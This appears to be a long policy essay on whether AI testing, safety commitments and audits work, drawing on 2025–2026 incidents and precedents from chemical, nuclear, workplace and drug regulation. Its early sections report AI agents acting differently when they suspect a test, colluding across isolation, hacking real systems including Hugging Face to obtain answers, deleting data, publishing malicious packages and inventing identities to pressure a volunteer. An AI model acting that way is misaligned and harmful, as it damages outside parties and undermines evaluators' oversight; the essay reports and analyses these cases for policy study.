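In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to apply rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered the reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it mentioned a test and more common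 if it did not. The training may have worked, but some of the improvement probably came from the model recognising the test.

It is difficult to hide a test from the AI system being tested. In one experiment listed among UK AISI's publications, an agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name despite attempts to prevent this, worked out who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

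A model can also mistake reality for a test. During cyber evaluations of several Claude models, a configuration error let the agents reach the real internet. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model usually continued its attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had earlier claimed that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise, but it withdrew that claim.

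A model's statement that it is being tested is therefore weak evidence of what it would do outside a test. Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect behaviour this serious, and the company considers predicting real behaviour from tests an open research problem.

### Tests that reached real systems

Testers switch off safeguards and give agents tools to see the worst a model can do. In 2026 such a test harmed outsiders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran a difficult set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which none of its models had solved. Agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. They then broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions. Many already had the right answers but continued because they expected the grading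 software to check their method too, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Anthropic found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the test's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. All four happened in tests from one outside supplier, which told the models that they had no internet access.

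British government testers also had an incident, described in UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In July, they ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. UK AISI found no real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

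The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access, to match the conditions of a real attacker. It had not told them to leave real people alone, and faulty instructions in some runs implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. UK AISI has since tightened its network controls and begun to monitor tests while they run.

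Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were bad (about 21 per cent), as was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are even less certain than the small number of runs would make them, because one agent left messages and accounts on a public website that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, so the method used for the confidence intervals above does not apply.

A law that required more testing would lead to more test runs with the safeguards off. The American guidance on control incidents, which followed in October, is voluntary, so legislators would have to set security rules for the testers as well as the developers. Those rules would make the tests less accurate, since an agent without internet access may do worse than a real attacker's agent.

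### Finding faults and certifying safety

Defenders of testing can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the tests are worth having. AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a larger exercise with the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 in AI agents. These faults were real whether or not the developers repaired them. If a red team gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot even once, the safeguard has failed. A test that finds no faults is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the testers may have missed the right question or run out of time.

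A legal pass mark would rely on that weaker kind of evidence. If a law blocked any model that completed UK AISI's simulated attack in at least five of ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would be blocked by chance about 15 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate of 60 per cent would pass about 17 per cent of the time. If its developer could submit it three times, it would have a 42 per cent chance of passing at least once.

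With 50 runs and a limit of 23 successes, both kinds of error would fall below 2 per cent. That could take five billion tokens for each model, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. The regulator would also have to specify the model version, token budget and tools, and decide what to do when an agent cheated or a task proved faulty.

Showing that the score predicts harm would be harder. Testers would need evidence that models that pass the simulated attack also help intruders attack hospitals with working defences, and that models that fail it do not. Researchers can publish a score with caveats and revise it later, but a regulator has to treat companies with the same score alike and defend its decision in court.

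China's chatbot tests avoid this difficulty because the regulator wants to control the answers themselves, whereas American and British officials mostly worry about what somebody might do with them. Even if a trial showed that a model made novices exactly 1.4 times as likely to succeed, legislators would still have to decide whether that was acceptable, given how the model also helps students and doctors.

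A law could use today's tests without setting a pass mark. It could require developers to fix or publicly explain any fault that testers demonstrate, without treating a clean result as proof that a model is safe.

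## Do AI companies follow safety rules and promises?

A duty to fix the faults that testers find would help only if developers complied. Most evidence on whether they would comply comes from voluntary promises, because laws on frontier AI are so new. But New York City's law on hiring software has applied since 2023, and researchers and state auditors have checked how employers responded.

### Voluntary frameworks and certificates

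A company may adopt NIST's risk management framework or seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, but no general law requires either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but more slowly than they are deploying AI. This is evidence only of adoption, and there appears to be no study showing that the framework or the standard changed what firms do.

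A study of whether certification changes firms' behaviour would have to separate the effect of the certificate from existing differences between firms that seek one and firms that don't. Suppose 40 per cent of certified makers of hiring software test every new version for bias, compared with 20 per cent of uncertified ones. If the figures were 35 and 15 per cent before anyone was certified, both groups improved by five points and the certificate made no visible difference. Researchers would therefore need records from before certification, which few firms publish.

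### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test their models with internal and external red teams, share information about dangers, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

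Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only documents the companies published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 per cent. The whole team discussed the rest.

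The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), Anthropic 24 (80 per cent) and Apple four (13 per cent). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 had published nothing that met any of the three indicators, and none met all three. Some of the best scores overstate how well the companies did. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no image or audio models got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent. All 16 got a point for joining a forum to share information, because they all belonged to NIST's consortium. Only OpenAI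 and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could protect its model weights well but keep its methods secret to avoid helping thieves. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly.

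A high score also does not show that the promise changed anything. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the promises better. If OpenAI was already meeting 20 of its 25 indicators before it signed, the promises could account for at most five. The researchers recommend that signatories report, for instance after six months, what they did about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway.

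### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks before the next international summit, in Paris in February 2025. In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. That is 60 per cent of the signatories, though xAI's framework was still a draft.

Some signatories had still not published a full safety framework more than a year later. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework from the Chinese company Z.ai and told the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Both had signed at Seoul, Z.ai under its former name, Zhipu. Companies that published later may have been responding to laws in California and the EU, so later counts are weaker evidence of whether the voluntary promise worked.

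The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Five companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

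| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The reviewers credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, which the companies published as legal deadlines approached. But the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking the crossing of a danger threshold to a decision about release.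 xAI scored lower overall than Z.ai, which had no framework, though the institute attributes Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese regulation.

The grades are useful for comparing companies at the top and bottom of the table, but small differences mean little. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's fall from C+ to C reflects worse conduct or stricter marking. The index also partly measures agreement with the institute's views, because one indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

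### Pledges that developers rewrote

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative.

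Anthropic made the best-known change to a company safety policy. In its 2023 policy, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

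Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. Suppose Calder is three months ahead of a less careful rival and pauses for five months to finish its safeguards. The rival then leads by two months, and the most capable model on the market has weaker protection than Calder's would have had. A pause by every developer would avoid this, and in mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed one. They would take part only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

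The index's reviewers called the retreat a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse it. The critics have a strong point about timing. Competition makes a developer want to skip a pause, so a pledge that lapses when rivals are close is unlikely to bind Anthropic in the situation it was written for.

In Anthropic's defence, a modest pledge that a company keeps may be worth more than an ambitious one that it would break under pressure. The same reviewers still ranked Anthropic first, and the index credits its new policy with commitments to third-party audits. The revision also proves only that the written promise changed, and nobody can know whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy, because it never publicly reached the point of having to.

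California's S.B. 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when the new policy took effect, but it did not prevent the change. It requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of a major change to a framework but does not forbid them from weakening their commitments.

### Cases where a framework faced a test

When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was its first launch to be treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to do so, arguing that the framework also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

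OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking skills with an ability to work alone for long periods. It had said so in the safety report it published with the model.

An outsider cannot easily say who was right, because the framework did not make clear whether both conditions had to be met or either was enough. If either was enough, OpenAI broke its framework. The company wrote the ambiguous text and then explained what it meant when the stricter reading would have been to its disadvantage, which is a good reason to have a regulator or an auditor settle the meaning before a release. The Midas Project sees a general pattern of companies setting commitments aside when they conflict with a launch.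 Its list cannot establish how common this is, because it tracks changes and violations but not cases where a company kept its word.

Developers sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It is hard to credit this to a safety framework, because Anthropic had strong commercial and legal reasons not to give criminals a model so good at finding software flaws, whatever its policy said. When Anthropic released a more heavily safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days under an export-control directive, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic could not rewrite that order as it could its own policy.

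### Reports that the public cannot see

S.B. 53 should produce better evidence on compliance, but most of it is confidential for now. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The office does not appear to have published a count of these summaries. CalMatters (2025) noted that the law does not provide full public visibility, and the statute exempts incident reports from public records requests. The office must start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents from 1 January 2027.

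Companies' responses to a related law may indicate how they treat light requirements. Since January 2026, California's A.B. 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did so before the state had enforced the law. xAI instead challenged the law in federal court, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. However, the two companies that complied had to change little about how they work to post a description.

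The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in S.B. 53, which requires a loss of control to be reported only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt, and Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office said at a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

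OpenAI announced the attack itself on 21 July, so the public did not depend on the law to learn about it. The following month the company asked California to strengthen S.B. 53, although it had opposed a stricter California bill in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. The proposal would legally require OpenAI's competitors to take precautions that OpenAI had already promised to take.

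### California's case against OpenAI

California's first big enforcement case on frontier AI rests mainly on laws much older than S.B. 53. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community. The state did not bring a separate claim for the penalties in S.B. 53, but a breach of that law could still matter, because violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" business practice.

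The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges broken assurances as well as harm from the attack. It says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control with constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

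Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit singled out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reporting and does not mean 80 cyberattacks.

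The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of customers a misleading claim affected, which could make the total much higher. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, remedies that probably matter more than the penalties.

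Four non-profits filed a similar suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under S.B. 53, so private groups have to sue under another law. The unfair competition law requires them to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for a charity that no AI agent attacked.

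These cases may eventually reveal more about developers' conduct than the reports under S.B. 53, because each side can demand documents from the other. But they are slow and begin after something has gone wrong.

### Europe's Code of Practice

Most leading Western developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, but there appears to be no public assessment yet of whether the signatories do what its safety chapter requires. Wang and colleagues' method would be easy to apply to the chapter because it is more specific than the White House promises, but the most important documents go to the European Commission's AI Office, not the public.

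The best indirect evidence is that Meta was among the companies that published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, even though it had refused to sign the Code. The AI Act's duties apply to Meta regardless, which suggests that the law influenced it more than the voluntary Code did. But California's law took effect in the same period, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two laws, and Meta may also have had other reasons.

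Little is publicly known about how the Commission has used its powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can send requests for information without announcing them, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that it has sent none.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* goes further than S.B. 53 because it requires an outside audit. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may not use an automated tool to choose among job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

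The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its "impact ratio". The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 for women and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and interpret the evidence. An employer that breaks the law can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so a full year could cost about $546,000.

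Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers for the published audits and notices to candidates that the law requires. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices from 13 (3.3 per cent).

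Most employers may have ignored the law, or it may not have applied to most of them. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. For example, an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 30 per cent, an interview 40 per cent and a written test 30 per cent is outside the law, because the score does not have the largest weight. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and do not have to explain their decision to anyone.

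The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody outside the companies knows. The 18 published audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 employers used one, but only 23 per cent if 78 did. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because a missing audit is not evidence of a violation.

Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the US agencies' 80 per cent rule. This could mean that the tools were mostly fair, or that employers with bad results stopped using the tool or decided with their lawyers that the law did not cover it. The law would have succeeded if employers dropped those tools and failed in its purpose if they kept using them without publishing an audit, but the public record would be the same in both cases.

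The state's later audit further supports the view that employers were breaking the law. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 possible ones. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

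These 17 were possible violations that no court had confirmed, and one company may account for several of them. Thirty-two companies are also weak evidence about employers across the city. But the gap between one and 17 shows that a regulator can record near-perfect compliance because it has not looked carefully. A regulator most needs to find employers that neither disclose that they use AI nor post an audit, but the department had particular trouble in those cases, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished.

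The department has promised to adopt most of the auditors' 13 recommendations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to expect stricter enforcement. This would show how many employers the law really covers, but finding out whether hiring had become fairer would also require comparing who got jobs before and after the law.

Frontier AI laws avoid part of New York's problem, because a regulator could list the few companies covered by S.B. 53 without searching hundreds of websites. But the developer is usually the first to judge whether an event counts as a critical incident, and often the only one that knows it happened. New York City could not find employers that concealed their use of ordinary software, and an escaped agent that its developer had not reported would be even harder to find. Legislators could reduce this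 problem if they required developers to record every loss of control, including those below the reporting threshold, and let inspectors read the records.

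## What standards and inspections achieved in other industries

Researchers can't yet tell whether audits and inspections under frontier AI laws reduce harm, because the laws are too new and too many of the records are secret. Older industries have decades of data on thousands of firms. In a few cases, regulators chose at random which firms to inspect, so researchers can compare the chosen firms with the rest, as in a medical trial.

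Random selection matters because firms that volunteer for a safety programme differ from those that don't. The economist David Levine gave an example in his testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt a safety method that does nothing. Over two years some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those qualify for the government's voluntary programme. The programme's members will then have low injury rates and a record of improvement, even though the method had no effect.

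AI regulators could hardly repeat such studies. If they chose three of six developers at random for audits, there would be only 20 possible selections. Even if all three audited companies did better than the other three, a split that extreme, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten. Factory injuries also happen every year, whereas the disasters that frontier AI laws target may never have happened.

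### A voluntary code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the whole chemical industry fell, and in 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to join. It had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

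King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. For example, companies had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each company decided how much to reduce and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

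The researchers followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal government. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members cut their relative emissions no faster than non-members, and more slowly in some of the statistical models. The slower improvement disappeared when the researchers compared each firm with its own past, so the evidence that membership made firms worse is weak.

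The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period. An association that reported only its members' emissions could have presented that as a success, but the comparison with non-members casts doubt on it. The study may make members look dirtier than they were if they reported their emissions more carefully, and its emissions data do not cover accidents or injuries.

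Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the problems that self-regulation programmes face. Poor performers join to improve their image, members do less than they promised because nobody can see what they do, and every firm benefits from the others' efforts. The same could happen with AI safety frameworks, since a developer also chooses most of its own targets.

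By 2002 the chemical industry had tightened its programme, replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping the programme fulfil its promise.

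Nuclear power offers a better precedent for self-regulation. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and its inspectors visit members' plants. King and Lenox cite research that found the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. They attribute this largely to the backing of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

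Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and their reputations depend on one another. But regulation had reduced competition between the nuclear utilities, so a careful operator did not lose customers to a careless one. AI developers compete over leads of a few months, and neither the US nor the UK has an AI regulator with a power comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant.

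### Certification with an outside audit

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, closely related to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It requires a facility to review its environmental practices, plan improvements and assign responsibility for them, but not to reduce pollution. Unlike the early Responsible Care program, it offers certification by outside auditors, who return every year.

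Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 American facilities under clean air laws, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. Over 2000 and 2001, certified facilities were out of compliance with the law 11.4 per cent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 per cent, a gap of about four days a year.

That raw gap may understate or overstate the effect, because certified facilities already differed from the others. For instance, inspectors visited them more often. The researchers therefore modelled which facilities would seek a certificate and took this into account when estimating compliance. They estimated that certification cut the time out of compliance by about 25 days a year. Most of this apparent benefit comes from the model, which assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to seek a certificate.

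In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, published the following year, Prakash and Potoski again concluded that certified firms on average pollute less and comply better. They suspect that ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care because of its outside audits, but they cannot test this with their data. They also do not claim that the standard would work if the law behind it were weaker. Clean air rules set definite requirements for certified plants, but no American law yet sets AI developers a comparable limit on dangerous capabilities.

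### Inspectors who arrive at random

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones in a study in *Science*. The inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs, and the researchers found no harm to employment, sales or credit ratings.

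The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspections often lead employers to keep better records. In the late 1980s, after regulators fined a few large plants for poor record-keeping, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled. The same effect could appear when California's emergency services office begins publishing summaries of AI incidents in 2027, since a rise in reported incidents might mean only that developers had become more honest.

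The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its inspections and so chose the comparison firms themselves. The Department of Labor, which reviewed the study, therefore rated the quality of its evidence as "moderate".

Federal inspections gave researchers larger samples. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some of the workplaces it inspected by lottery from those with the highest injury rates. Arnold Ventures funded a study of this lottery, and its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, reports a small effect on injuries that narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis of the programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), found a larger effect.

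Cave, Dieterle and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of OSHA's SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design*, ran a separate trial of the programme, but it was too small to detect effects of a useful size. They also compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that triggered an inspection. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces on either side of a similar cut-off.

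| Study | Method | Workplaces | Effect of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Random inspections, matched comparison firms | 818 | 9.4 per cent fewer injuries |
| Arnold Ventures | Federal lottery | 13,251 | 3 per cent fewer serious injuries among those chosen (p = 0.07) |
| Johnson and colleagues | Federal lottery | Same programme | 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years |
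| Cave and colleagues | Randomised trial | 2,520 | None detected |
| Cave and colleagues | Injury-rate cut-off | 7,045 | None detected |
| Li and Singleton | Injury-rate cut-off | Same programme | 1.6 fewer serious cases per 100 full-time workers |

The two lottery results differ partly because they count different workplaces as inspected. Inspectors never visited about a fifth of the chosen workplaces, and within three years they visited about a quarter of those not chosen, which shrinks the gap between the groups. Inspections probably reduce injuries, but the effect is hard to detect even among thousands of workplaces. The visits were cheap, at roughly $3,400 each. Johnson and colleagues estimate that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

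### Who pays the auditor

The evidence most relevant to proposals for licensed AI verifiers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a certificate that the regulator renewed every two years and could withdraw for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

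Plants chose and paid their auditors, and everyone involved considered the reports unreliable. Some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. In half of them they changed four things:

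1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. A separate technical agency repeated the measurements at a random fifth of the visits, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

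In the ordinary system, 29 per cent of the readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of them clustered just below it. The new system made such false readings 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so better auditors alone cannot explain the improvement. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

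The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or re-checking mattered most. The evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own is weaker. The researchers caution that the result may not carry over to other sectors or countries.

The comparison nonetheless raises doubts about the FRONTIER Act. Its licences, the threat of losing them and its limits on conflicts of interest resemble safeguards that Gujarat already had when its auditors were misreporting. Developers would also choose and pay their own verifiers, as audited firms did in Gujarat. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation is closer to the experiment because it has a central fund and one government-assigned verifier.

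Neither proposal contains an exact equivalent of the unannounced second measurement. For AI, another team could repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the verifier's tests on the same version of the model. Two honest teams can get different scores by chance, so the second team should also read the records of the first team's runs to check that the runs took place as described.

### Approval before sale

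The main precedent for requiring state approval of AI models is the 1962 American law that made companies prove a drug's effectiveness before selling it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman reported that companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. He used the size of the drug market in earlier years to predict how many they would have introduced without the law, and found no such fall in the predicted numbers.

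Peltzman then estimated what patients lost from the missing drugs and what they saved by not buying useless ones. He found that the losses were much larger, and that the law was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

Later work weakens this conclusion. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not adopt the same law. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so something besides the American law was making drugs harder to find. The law also had substantial benefits. After 1962 the FDA had to review the effectiveness of drugs already on sale, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

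A slow approval system can be made faster. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire reviewers, on the condition that it meet review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

Deadlines may also lead regulators to approve products too hastily. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the pattern is real, it matters for the American AI Security Act, under which a developer can release its model if the review is late. That rule would give the testing agency an even stronger reason to hurry.

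An economic assessment of AI approval would need data like Peltzman's. He could count new drugs and observe what doctors prescribed once they had learned which ones worked. Nobody can yet observe the harm that a withheld AI model would have done, so a study of an AI approval law might count the delays accurately but miss most of the benefits.

### Approval from within the company

In October 2018 and March 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor made a new flight-control system push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The system relied on a single sensor, and the pilots' manuals did not describe it.

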